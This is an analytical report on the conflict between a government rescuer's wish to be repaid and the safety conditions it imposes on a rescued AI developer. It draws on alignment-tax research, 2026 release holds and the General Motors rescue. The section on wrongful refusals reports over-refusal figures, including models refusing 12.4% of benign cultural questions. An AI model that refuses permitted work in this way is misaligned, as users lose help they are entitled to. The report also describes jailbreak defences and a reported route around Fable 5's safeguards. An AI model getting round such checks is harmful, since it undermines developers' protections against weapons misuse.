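# Conflict between safety conditions and a rescued AI firm's commercial recovery

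## How a rescuer's wish to be repaid can conflict with its safety conditions

In a rescue, a government keeps a failing firm operating with money, a loan or a guarantee. Governments seldom give the money away. They take shares in the firm or lend to it, so the value of their claim depends on how the firm does afterwards. They also attach conditions. Some protect the taxpayer, but others may protect people who have nothing to do with the firm. For an artificial intelligence (AI) firm, one such condition might be that outsiders test each new model before it goes on sale. Testing takes time and money, so an office that requires it lowers the value of the government's own claim and may be tempted to drop the requirement.

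Governments have met versions of this conflict at car makers, insurers and nuclear operators. On the public record, none has yet rescued a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, so evidence on how a rescuer would treat one has to come from other industries. People have argued about the idea since November 2025, when Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke of a federal "backstop" for its borrowing. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her as saying that a backstop would make the financing cheaper and let the company carry more debt. US officials soon dismissed the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). In November 2026, with technology shares falling, a watchdog group called the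 Revolving Door Project demanded that lawmakers rule out any such rescue, as Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* reported.

### What the government receives and what it can ask for

Eight large American companies received more than $447 billion in exceptional help between autumn 2008 and June 2010, according to *Financial Assistance* (2010), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. In return, the government took several kinds of claim. Common stock carries a vote and a proportional share of the company. Preferred stock usually ranks ahead of common stock for dividends and in a liquidation. A warrant is an option to buy shares later at a price set now. A loan entitles the lender to a set sum and no more. With a guarantee, the government pays nothing at first but promises to cover losses if they occur. Citigroup, a bank, had such a guarantee for part of its assets, paid for it in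 preferred shares and never claimed on it.

A government's stake is the shares it holds in the firm. Its repayment interest is its wish to get back what it put in, by selling shares, collecting on loans or taking a cut of revenue. Its exit is the sale or repayment that ends its claim.

A safety condition is a term of the rescue that requires or forbids conduct in order to reduce harm to others. Suppose a rescued developer must give each new model to an outside tester for 60 days and may not release it without the tester's approval. This veto lets the tester impose a release hold, which is a delay, pause or restriction of a model's release for safety reasons. A tester without a veto cannot impose a hold, and the developer's lost sales come mostly from the hold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical reading of a regulatory framework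 that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block a release, whereas the government could block or reverse one under the framework that its competitor Anthropic published eight days later.

The 60-day condition could fail in four ways. The drafters may write it weakly, for example by requiring "independent testing" without naming a tester, a method or a pass mark. The Institute for Security and Technology finds roughly this fault in OpenAI's framework, which specifies the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that everything else depends on. After signing, the office in charge may grant exceptions, perhaps for "minor updates", and the developer may then classify most of its updates as minor. The office may also keep the wording but never check compliance. Finally, it may waive the condition,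 which formally releases the firm from it, whereas weakening a condition leaves it in place but softens it through exceptions, lower thresholds or lax enforcement.

Waivers tend to be documented, but weak drafting and lax enforcement are much harder to see from outside, so a rescuer with no waivers on file may still have let its conditions lapse. Weak conditions can also have causes other than a wish to be repaid. Davidoff (2011), in *Uncomfortable Embrace*, a study of the American rescues, argues that the US Treasury failed to negotiate full commercial terms and gave up too much control over the firms, partly because officials were uneasy about owning companies. An investor who cared only about money would have asked for more. GAO also found that Treasury took time to develop a plan for monitoring whether firms kept to their limits on pay and dividends. That delay seems to have had more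 to do with the office being set up in a hurry than with protecting the value of its shares.

### The choice as a formula

A deliberately crude formula isolates the part that repayment plays. The office that decides on a condition gives way when

r · s · ΔV > b · B

where

- ΔV is the firm value that the condition costs;
- s is the share of that loss that falls on the government's claim;
- B is the harm to others that the condition can be expected to prevent, in money;
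- r and b are the weights that the office puts on repayment and on safety.

Sostav's *OpenAI привлекла первые $11 млрд*, a Russian trade outlet's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and at $1.25 trillion in a later round. OpenAI is not a failing firm, and the rest of this example is assumed. If the government held 10% of the firm, its stake would be worth $85.2 billion at the March valuation. If the testing condition cost 3% of the firm's value, or $25.56 billion, the government would bear about $2.56 billion of that. If the condition also prevented $5 billion of expected harm, an office that counts each dollar of repayment at full value (r = 1) would drop the condition only if b were below about 0.51, meaning that it counted a dollar of harm to others as worth less than roughly half a dollar of its own return.

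The table varies the stake while keeping r = 1, the 3% cost and the $5 billion of harm fixed. The 5% row matches the size of the stake that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

| Government's holding | Loss to the government | Office gives way if b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a firm worth $852 billion | $1.28 billion | 0.26 |
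| 10% of a firm worth $852 billion | $2.56 billion | 0.51 |
| 10% of a firm worth $1.25 trillion | $3.75 billion | 0.75 |
| 100% of a firm worth $852 billion | $25.56 billion | 5.11 |

In the last row, a full owner that weighs safety and money equally would drop the condition. That might be right if the $25.56 billion were a loss to society as a whole. Usually the loss would be smaller for society than for the developer, because customers who cannot buy the held-back model may buy a competitor's. The formula predicts when an office will drop a condition, but it cannot show that doing so was wrong. To show that, one would need to know that the same office would have enforced the condition if it had no stake.

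ΔV is also easier to measure than B, which favours repayment over safety. If the firm's shares trade, investors put a price on ΔV within hours of an announcement, while B is an estimate of something that has not happened. An official who wants to relax a safety condition never has to admit to a low b. They can find a consultant who estimates a low B, and nobody outside the office can tell which of the two explains the decision.

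### Loans to a firm in trouble

For a shareholder, s is the percentage it owns. For a lender, s depends on the firm's financial condition. *Private Profits and Public Business*, an article in the Texas Law Review, restates the textbook point that creditors of a financially sound company do not care about small changes in its value, because the company can pay them either way. Suppose a developer has assets worth $70 billion and owes $60 billion to the government, its only creditor. A safety condition that reduces the value of the assets by 3% leaves $67.9 billion, which still covers the debt, so s is roughly zero.

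Now suppose the assets are worth $50 billion. The government can recover no more than the assets are worth, so if the condition lowers their value by 3%, the government bears the full $1.5 billion loss. A 10% owner of a debt-free firm of the same value would lose $0.15 billion. With $5 billion of harm at stake as before, the lender drops the condition if b is below 0.3, and the shareholder does so only if b is below 0.03. A guarantee has much the same effect as the loan, because the guarantor pays the shortfall, which grows by a dollar for every dollar of value the assets lose.

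The conflict is therefore likely to be sharpest early in a rescue, when the firm is weakest and the conditions are newest. Friar's remark about extra debt supports this, because a guarantee that lets a developer borrow more also makes it more likely that the developer's assets will one day be worth less than its debts.

Rescuers sometimes knowingly accept a loss of this kind for a public aim. Treasury was for a time both a lender to and a shareholder in General Motors (GM) and Chrysler, and as a lender it required them to make a certain portion of their vehicles in the United States. GAO noted that such requirements could lower the share price and so the government's own return. It is less clear that a rescuer would accept such a loss for safety, because workers and members of Congress support domestic car production, while the people a safety test protects may not know that they needed protection.

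### The firm's leverage and the promise to enforce

Before the government pays, it can walk away and the firm cannot, but payment more or less reverses their positions. *Private Profits and Public Business* describes this pattern, which economists call holdup, in defence, electricity and banking. Once a project is under way, the government's threats and promises often lose credibility because it depends on a supplier that it cannot easily replace or allow to fail. Regulators then often let the supplier raise its revenues to cover unplanned costs.

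A rescued AI developer could warn that its researchers will leave for a competitor if a condition keeps their work from being released. The Texas article, which favours giving government more say inside such firms, concedes that the power to dismiss executives or cut their pay may make talent harder to attract. The developer could also warn that it may fail again. In the example of the 10% stake, suppose the office comes to believe that enforcing the test raises the chance of a second, total failure by two percentage points. The expected cost of enforcement rises from 3% of the firm's value to 5%, the government's part of it rises from $2.56 billion to $4.26 billion, and the office now gives way if b is below 0.85 instead of 0.51. It would not be hard to persuade an official that the risk is two points higher, particularly when the official relies on the firm's managers for much of the information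 about its finances.

The strength of this leverage depends on how replaceable the developer is. A naval shipyard may have no substitute, but there are several frontier developers, and the government could hold firm if one of them could take on the failed firm's customers and staff. If officials regard the failed firm itself as a strategic asset, the government cannot hold firm, or believes it cannot.

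Even if the firm made no threats, the government would have a commitment problem. Its promise to enforce the safety conditions is valuable at signing, since legislators may approve the money only because of it. Once the money has been paid, the promise no longer serves that purpose, but keeping it still has a cost. Suppose the government paid $2.56 billion less for its 10% stake because the price allowed for the testing condition. After the deal closed, it could gain that $2.56 billion by waiving the condition. The other shareholders would gain $23 billion, so they would probably press for a waiver.

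The obvious penalties, such as calling in the loan if the developer releases an untested model, do not help much. If a lender is owed $60 billion by a developer with $50 billion of assets, both sides know that calling in the loan would bankrupt the developer and recover $50 billion at best.

A reputation for firmness could be worth more to the government than the money, because if it yields once, the next firm will expect it to yield again. GAO makes a broader argument about moral hazard, the tendency of rescued firms and their competitors to take more risk because they count on another rescue, and recommends terms that make assistance unattractive except in dire circumstances. But that reputation is useful only if there are more rescues, and Davidoff expects government ownership of American companies to remain quite rare. An official who will never handle another rescue has little reason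 to sacrifice this one for a later one.

### Why corporate law constrains a government shareholder poorly

A promise binds better if someone else can enforce it in court, as someone usually can when the promise comes from a private controlling shareholder. GM, Citigroup and the insurer AIG were all incorporated in Delaware. In *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock (2010) explain how Delaware law treats an owner who uses control of a company for its own ends. The owner has a duty of loyalty to the other shareholders. If it stands on both sides of a transaction, the transaction must pass an "entire fairness" test, which covers both the price and how the parties dealt with each other, and a court can block the deal or award damages.

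Kahan and Rock then consider the Treasury as the owner. In their hypothetical case, it controls a car maker and a finance company, and presses the finance company to lend to the car maker on easy terms. The finance company's other shareholders lose money, but under the doctrine of sovereign immunity they can't sue the federal government without its consent. Three statutes give limited consent. One covers torts (civil wrongs) but excludes discretionary decisions. Another covers contracts and certain claims under federal law, but creates no rights of its own. The third allows a court to stop an agency's action but not to award damages. Kahan and Rock rate the plaintiffs' prospects as uncertain under all three.

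The directors are easier to sue, since Delaware courts can hear a case against them. Directors of a rescued firm are well placed to argue in their defence that a company dependent on the government for its next bailout serves its own interest by staying on good terms with it. Whether a court would accept this is unsettled. Kahan and Rock advise Delaware's judges to avoid such cases on procedural grounds, because Congress could respond to a ruling against the Treasury by taking corporate law away from the state altogether. In a second article, *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock (2011) write that federal rules have "largely displaced, but hardly replaced" the Delaware restrictions. They also examined arrangements meant to keep politics out, including nonvoting stock, independent directors and trusts, and concluded that none gives the other shareholders robust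 protection.

Even if Delaware law applied in full to the Treasury, it would protect the money of minority shareholders and do nothing for the people at risk from an unsafe model. Waiving the 60-day test would leave the developer's other owners $23 billion better off, so they would have a grievance only if the government enforced it. The law might therefore add some pressure to waive the test.

Kahan and Rock's observations about informal influence bear more directly on safety. They argue that owning shares gives officials almost unlimited chances to make suggestions, and makes the interference less visible and so less politically damaging. In one of their examples, Congressman Barney Frank telephoned GM's chief executive about a parts warehouse that GM planned to close in Massachusetts, and it stayed open. The episode shows how an owner's conditions might soften without anyone amending a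 document, but it isn't evidence for the repayment motive, because Frank was trying to save a local facility and was not thinking of the Treasury's return. The influence may also reach beyond the one firm. Pargendler's *State Ownership and Corporate Governance* examines whether a state that holds shares distorts the corporate law that applies to everyone else. By the same logic, a government with a stake in one AI developer might prefer lighter safety rules for all of them.

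### What works in favour of enforcement

Accidents also cost owners money, so if the testing condition makes the developer less likely to destroy itself, ΔV has to be net of that benefit. If the test again costs 3% of the firm's value but lowers the chance of an accident that would wipe out the firm by one percentage point, the net cost is 2%. The government's share of that is $1.7 billion, and the threshold for b falls to 0.34. If the test lowers the chance by three percentage points, the conflict disappears, and even a government that cares only about its stake should insist on the test. The conflict is hardest to resolve when the harm would fall mostly on outsiders and the developer would survive it.

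Even then the government may end up paying. Oxford Law Blogs' *Four Inconvenient Truths about Fannie and Freddie* (2016) argues that maximising shareholder wealth is hard to defend as the goal of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, because the government implicitly stands behind trillions of dollars of their securities and so keeps much of the residual risk. An AI disaster could likewise cost the government money through emergency spending, compensation and lost tax. If 40% of the harm fell on the government's accounts, an official who considered only those accounts as a whole would have a b of 0.4.

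Few officials are responsible for the accounts as a whole. When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued AIG, it placed the government's shares in a trust with three trustees. Davidoff reports that they were told to run the company with a view to repaying the government and, beyond that, to avoid disrupting financial markets. GAO saw merit in the trust because it separated the ownership of AIG from the government's work as a regulator. The separation helps a safety condition only if the regulator remains responsible for that condition. Trustees with a mandate like AIG's would have a high r and, for any harm outside the financial markets, no instruction to give b any weight.

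Government ownership does not always change how a firm behaves, either. Kole and Mulherin (1997), in *The Government as a Shareholder*, studied companies that the US government held temporarily and found no significant difference in performance from private firms in the same industries. This is reassuring about political meddling but less so about safety, since a government owner that behaves like a private one presumably has the same reasons to dislike a costly test.

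The strongest protection is probably to give power over the safety conditions to somebody with no interest in repayment. An independent regulator, meaning a safety authority that does not answer to the office managing the stake, has an r of zero, so under the formula it never gives way for the sake of the shares. It may still give way for other reasons, such as lobbying or fear of job losses. The American bank rescues had a similar arrangement. Treasury invested in Bank of America and Citigroup while the existing bank supervisors continued to oversee them, and GAO expected that supervision to continue after the banks had repaid. A condition that exists only in the rescue contract ends when the government exits. If the government wants its money back quickly and the firm wants to be rid of the test, they can end the condition by settling the debt, without anyone waiving it.

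## What safety measures cost an AI developer

The 3% loss of firm value from the 60-day test in the earlier examples was an assumption. AI researchers have tried to measure costs of this kind under the name "alignment tax". Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as the people responsible for it intend, and the alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system safe, compared with the unsafe alternative. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because much of it takes the form of staff time, computing power and weaker performance. If the tax is small, a rescuer gives up little by enforcing its safety conditions, and they barely conflict with repayment.

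### The argument and its history

*Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, a forum essay, credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the tax: getting developers to accept it, through persuasion or by helping them coordinate so that they all do, and reducing it by making algorithms easier to align. Attaching safety conditions to a firm's rescue is a way to make that one developer accept the tax.

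Researchers soon began to study the idea in experiments. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) names Askell and colleagues (2021) as the first to study whether aligned language models are weaker than unaligned ones. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) then encountered the problem at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained further to follow instructions.

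Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, distinguished three burdens that alignment can place on a developer in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss in what the model can do. A development tax is the money, computing power and staff time that go into alignment. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to sell. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date.

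InstructGPT incurred all three. Leike reports that the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and that OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. He roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as GPT-3. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later cut it to about three.

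Leike also proposed expressing lost performance in money by counting the extra computing power that the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He puts the tax at 40% for a model that has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but it should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

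Applied to a rescued firm, the argument runs:

1. A safety measure costs the developer money, performance or time.
2. Competitors that skip the measure take some of its customers.
3. A developer that is short of money will therefore ask for relief from the measure.

Leike made the first two claims himself. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because business customers who connect their software to a model can easily switch suppliers. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter limits than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He conceded that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

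He also specified that companies cannot afford a large tax *if nobody enforces the same standard on all of them*. A law that binds every developer removes most of the advantage of skipping a safety measure, whereas a rescue condition binds only the developer that took the money and leaves its competitors free to skip the measure. His argument therefore applies more strongly to rescue conditions than to ordinary regulation.

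### Computing power and wrongful refusals

The best cost figures from a working product are for a defence against jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to make a model give out information its developer meant it to withhold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this defence, which Anthropic built around its Claude models. It uses two classifiers, separate models that sort text into harmful and harmless. The team wrote rules about what Claude may and may not discuss, had a language model generate thousands of examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off.

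In automated tests, a model guarded by classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The refusal figure is uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, says the figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The effect amounts to about 19 conversations. The paper also reports 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, but these were on an earlier prototype that refused far more often. The low refusal figure and the most impressive evidence of security therefore come from different versions.

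A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that needs much less computing power. (Leike, by then at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.) A "probe", a calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing, screens every conversation and adds almost no computation. The probe passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025 and compared it with the older design and two intermediate ones.

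| Design | Extra computing (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (2026) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The arithmetic supports the claimed saving in computing power. The new overhead is 3.5% of the original 23.7%, or about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The same page's claim that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is much less well supported. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for the 2025 design on real traffic, which makes the drop a little under a third. Most of the claimed improvement comes from using the unreliable 2025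 estimate of 0.38% as the starting point. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

The security gain is also estimated from only a few jailbreaks. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the three or four expected at the older design's rate.

Even so, one refusal in 2,000 conversations is a small burden. The refusals are probably not spread evenly across customers. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemistry laboratory may get refusals that most users never see. The figures also cover only safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they come from the company that sells the product.

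For a rescuer, the fall from 23.7% to about 1% matters more than either number. A developer may be right that a condition is burdensome, but that may no longer be true a year later. If the rescuer grants a permanent exception based on the first figure, it gives up the safeguard just before the burden becomes small.

### Lost reasoning ability

Other safety measures change the model itself. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Tax* on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, a freely available model of moderate size, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version used the DirectRefusal dataset, whose answers contain a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal. Another used SafeChain, whose answers reason at length first. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and counted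 its harmful answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts.

| Model | AIME24 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

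DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but lowered its reasoning score by 30.91 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.09 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. (The paper's text gives that reduction as 29.1 points, but its table implies 29.6.) SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME24 amounts to three of the test's 30 questions.

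Results from two other models of the same size show how much the effect of safety training depends on the match between model and data. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the science test by about one point. It lowered the score of a model called LIMO by eight points, and LIMO's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but they limit the claim to their own procedure, which was crude. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors and included no reasoning problems to preserve that skill, whereas OpenAI had mixed in older material years before to limit this kind of loss. A frontier developer would presumably take more care. The experiment is better evidence of how a rushed firm might damage its model than of how much capability a developer must give up for safety.

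Later work mostly treats the loss as something that better training can remove. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the tax still significant and offers a training method that it claims preserves general abilities. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports a way to improve reasoning without making the model less safe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. Researchers who propose a remedy have some reason to call the problem serious and the remedy effective, so others need to test these claims. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is more neutral and finds that studies of the tax measure different things and together do not justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

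The definition matters too. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compares a model's reasoning score before safety training, J(θ₀), with its score afterwards, J(θ):

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ) if the score falls, and zero otherwise.

Measuring only the loss of reasoning ability leaves out refusals, and a model can reason as well as before while refusing paying customers' requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a broader measure, the loss of useful answers to harmless questions. It compares each model with its own unaligned version so that a weakness the model already had in some language is not attributed to safety measures.

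Refusals can be frequent. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive cultural questions about 16 countries and 12.4% of benign ones. The gap between the two rates did not depend on model size, but it grew with each further stage of training in the two model families where the researchers could follow the stages. Both rates are far higher than Anthropic's one in 2,000, though the study's questions were chosen to be difficult, unlike those in ordinary traffic.

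Safety measures usually cost a developer something, but how much depends heavily on the skill and time the developer puts into them. The same protection is likely to cost more for a firm that has just lost staff and money.

### The release holds of 2026

Leike's third cost, delay, is harder to engineer away when an outside tester sets the timetable. Several models met a release hold in 2026.

Anthropic initially chose to give only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months after that judgement, on June 9, it put Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, on general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

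Three days later, on June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

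The government's reasons are known mostly through Anthropic. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports the company's account that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the method was to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic called the problem minor, said that other models on sale could do the same, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but its point about other models is fair if true, because holding back one product would then remove little of the danger.

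The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, write that the company first had to satisfy the White House that it could limit attempts to bypass the safeguards. It also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time over an unrelated contract dispute, so safety may not have been either side's only concern. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

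Fable 5 was still restricted when it came back. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports usage limits of 50% and a new classifier that may block harmless requests. On September 1, Anthropic released an upgraded version, cut costs for some users and adjusted its safety interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents these changes as a response to customers' concerns. Customers would welcome such an adjustment to the safety interventions whether it removed only false alarms or let more harmful requests through.

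In 2026, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, paused training, restricted the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These measures would hurt revenue in different ways. A developer that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, so it loses revenue later, when the next model is late. If it restricts one feature, it loses mainly the customers who wanted that feature, such as security firms. If it shelves a model, it loses whatever the model would have earned beyond its predecessor and can't recover the money spent on training it.

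Public accounts of the Fable 5 suspension do not establish whether Anthropic's revenue fell. A fall would also be a poor test of whether the suspension cost the company money, because a fast-growing company can lose a lot to a suspension and still report higher revenue than in the quarter before. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most of what Anthropic lost was business it had not yet won. Its older models stayed available, and customers who went back to them still paid Anthropic. National Law Review advised companies to consider rerouting their software, which suggests real disruption but does not show how much money was lost.

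OpenAI's gain is just as hard to see. Customers could switch to GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was unavailable, but OpenAI soon came under government pressure too and limited its own new model, which narrowed its advantage.

These cases suggest that developers don't always avoid safety costs when they can. Anthropic held Mythos back without being ordered to, though it could afford to do so, with a valuation that Ghaffary and Eastland put at $965 billion. When the government imposed a hold that Anthropic thought mistaken, the company's executives spent the following weeks negotiating to end it, even though the company was not short of money. A developer with three months of cash left would presumably negotiate harder.

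### What a three-month hold would cost

An unconfirmed press report puts OpenAI's revenue at a rate of about $70 billion a year. Suppose a developer of that size holds back a model for three months, and the hold withholds 10% of its revenue during that time. The loss is

$70 billion × 0.25 × 0.10 = $1.75 billion.

The 10% is an assumption, and the estimated loss changes in proportion to it. The developer loses less profit than revenue because it avoids the cost of serving the customers it turns away. If that cost is 40 cents for each dollar of revenue, the developer saves $0.7 billion and its net loss is $1.05 billion. A developer that has already committed to paying for its data centres saves much less. Some customers will also not come back. If a fifth of the withheld business stays with a competitor for another year, the developer loses a further $1.4 billion in revenue.

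Under the same assumptions, the developer spends 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, or $28 billion a year, on computing to serve its customers. Running classifiers on all customer traffic would add $6.6 billion a year at the 2025 overhead of 23.7%, far more than the hold costs. At the 2026 overhead of about 1%, they would add $0.28 billion, about a sixth of the cost of the hold. Delay is now the larger expense here mainly because classifier overhead fell so much.

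The effect on the government's stake depends heavily on whether the hold happens once or recurs. A single loss of $1.75 billion is about 0.2% of the firm's value, using the earlier valuation of $852 billion, and a 10% shareholder's part of it is $175 million. An official would need little courage to enforce a condition with that effect. But a condition that requires a test before every major release might cause a similar hold every year, which would lower annual revenue by 2.5% for as long as the condition lasts. If the firm's value falls in the same proportion, the loss is $21.3 billion and the government's part is $2.13 billion. The 2.5% fall is close to the 3% assumed in the formula for giving way, so that assumption was reasonable.

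It also suggests that a developer will ask for changes to the testing procedure itself. Relief from all future tests is worth far more than relief from one, so "streamlining" the procedure may be worth more to the firm than a waiver for the model now waiting.

### When safety earns money

Safety measures can also bring in money. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, another forum essay, argues that alignment may sometimes leave a developer better off, and InstructGPT offers some support. Leike reports that people preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Most customers wanted a model that did what they asked. He adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions. A rescue condition will usually be more like a content restriction than like training to be helpful.

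Safety measures can also bring in or save money. A hospital or bank may prefer a supplier whose models have passed an outside test, and an insurer may charge that supplier less. Preventing incidents has commercial value too. If a better safeguard would have satisfied the Commerce Department in June, then Anthropic should count nearly three weeks without Fable 5 among the losses from not having it. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* similarly suggests that after public embarrassments, YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wished they had been more careful, but that before such an event, the fear of a faster rival is more vivid than the fear of an accident.

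Timing is a further obstacle for a firm short of cash. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million now and brings in $500 million three years later through new customers and lower insurance premiums. A healthy developer that can borrow at 8% a year values that future income at $397 million today, so the safeguard is a good investment. A failing developer might have to pay 25%, if anyone will lend to it at all. At that rate the same income is worth $256 million today, and the safeguard loses money. The failing firm's managers could agree with safety advocates about trust and insurance and still reasonably ask for a waiver. They may also doubt that the firm will exist in three years.

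The government does not face the same obstacle, because it borrows more cheaply than either firm. It could set aside $300 million of the rescue money for the safeguard, and the developer would then have no reason to object to the expense. This works for computing power and staff, but it helps much less with a release hold, because a government payment would not bring back the customers the developer is losing to a competitor.

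## The US Treasury as General Motors' largest shareholder, 2009 to 2013

General Motors is the best-documented case of a rescuer owning a stake in a company while imposing non-financial conditions on it. From July 2009 the US Treasury owned most of GM's shares. It had also lent GM money under an agreement that restricted where the company built its cars, what it paid its executives and whether it could own a jet. In December 2012 Treasury used one letter to sell shares back to GM and give up some of those conditions.

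The case shows how the Treasury, as an owner that wanted its money back, treated terms that might have reduced the amount it recovered. None of those terms was a safety condition. Another department enforced the federal safety rules for GM's cars.

### The terms of the rescue

Treasury put $49.5 billion into GM. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009) divides this into $19.4 billion before the company's bankruptcy in June 2009 and $30.1 billion afterwards. The money came from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a fund that Congress created in 2008 to stabilise the financial system. In July 2009 a new company with far less debt bought most of the old one's working assets. Treasury received 60.8% of the new company's common stock and $2.1 billion of its preferred stock, and the new company agreed to repay $6.7 billion as a loan.

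It had little hope of recovering everything. The loan and the preferred stock covered $8.8 billion, so the common shares had to bring in the other $40.7 billion. For a 60.8% holding to be worth that much, the whole company had to be worth

$40.7 billion ÷ 0.608 = $66.9 billion.

The old GM was worth $57 billion at its peak in 2000. Treasury objected that the restructured company was not comparable with the old one, but its own analysis also found a full recovery unlikely. From the start, therefore, Treasury's interest in repayment was a wish to limit its loss.

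The credit agreement required GM to:

- use "commercially reasonable best efforts" to keep US manufacturing at 90% or more of the level in its business plan;
- follow the pay rules that Congress had set for companies receiving TARP money;
- limit its spending on travel, events and offices;
- report how it used the government's money and warn Treasury of certain problems in its pension plans;
- maintain internal controls to ensure that it kept to the rules on pay, aircraft and expenses.

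The rule on aircraft began with the first rescue loan. General Motors (2009) told investors that the loan required it to divest its corporate aircraft. GM's executives had angered the public by flying to Washington in company jets for hearings on a possible rescue.

The manufacturing condition was weaker than it looks, because a company that promises commercially reasonable efforts can miss the target without breaking its promise if hitting it would have made no business sense. Treasury evidently knew how to write a firmer condition, since it set a fixed test for Chrysler, which it rescued at the same time. Chrysler had to build 40% of its US sales volume in the United States or keep US production at 90% or more of its 2008 level.

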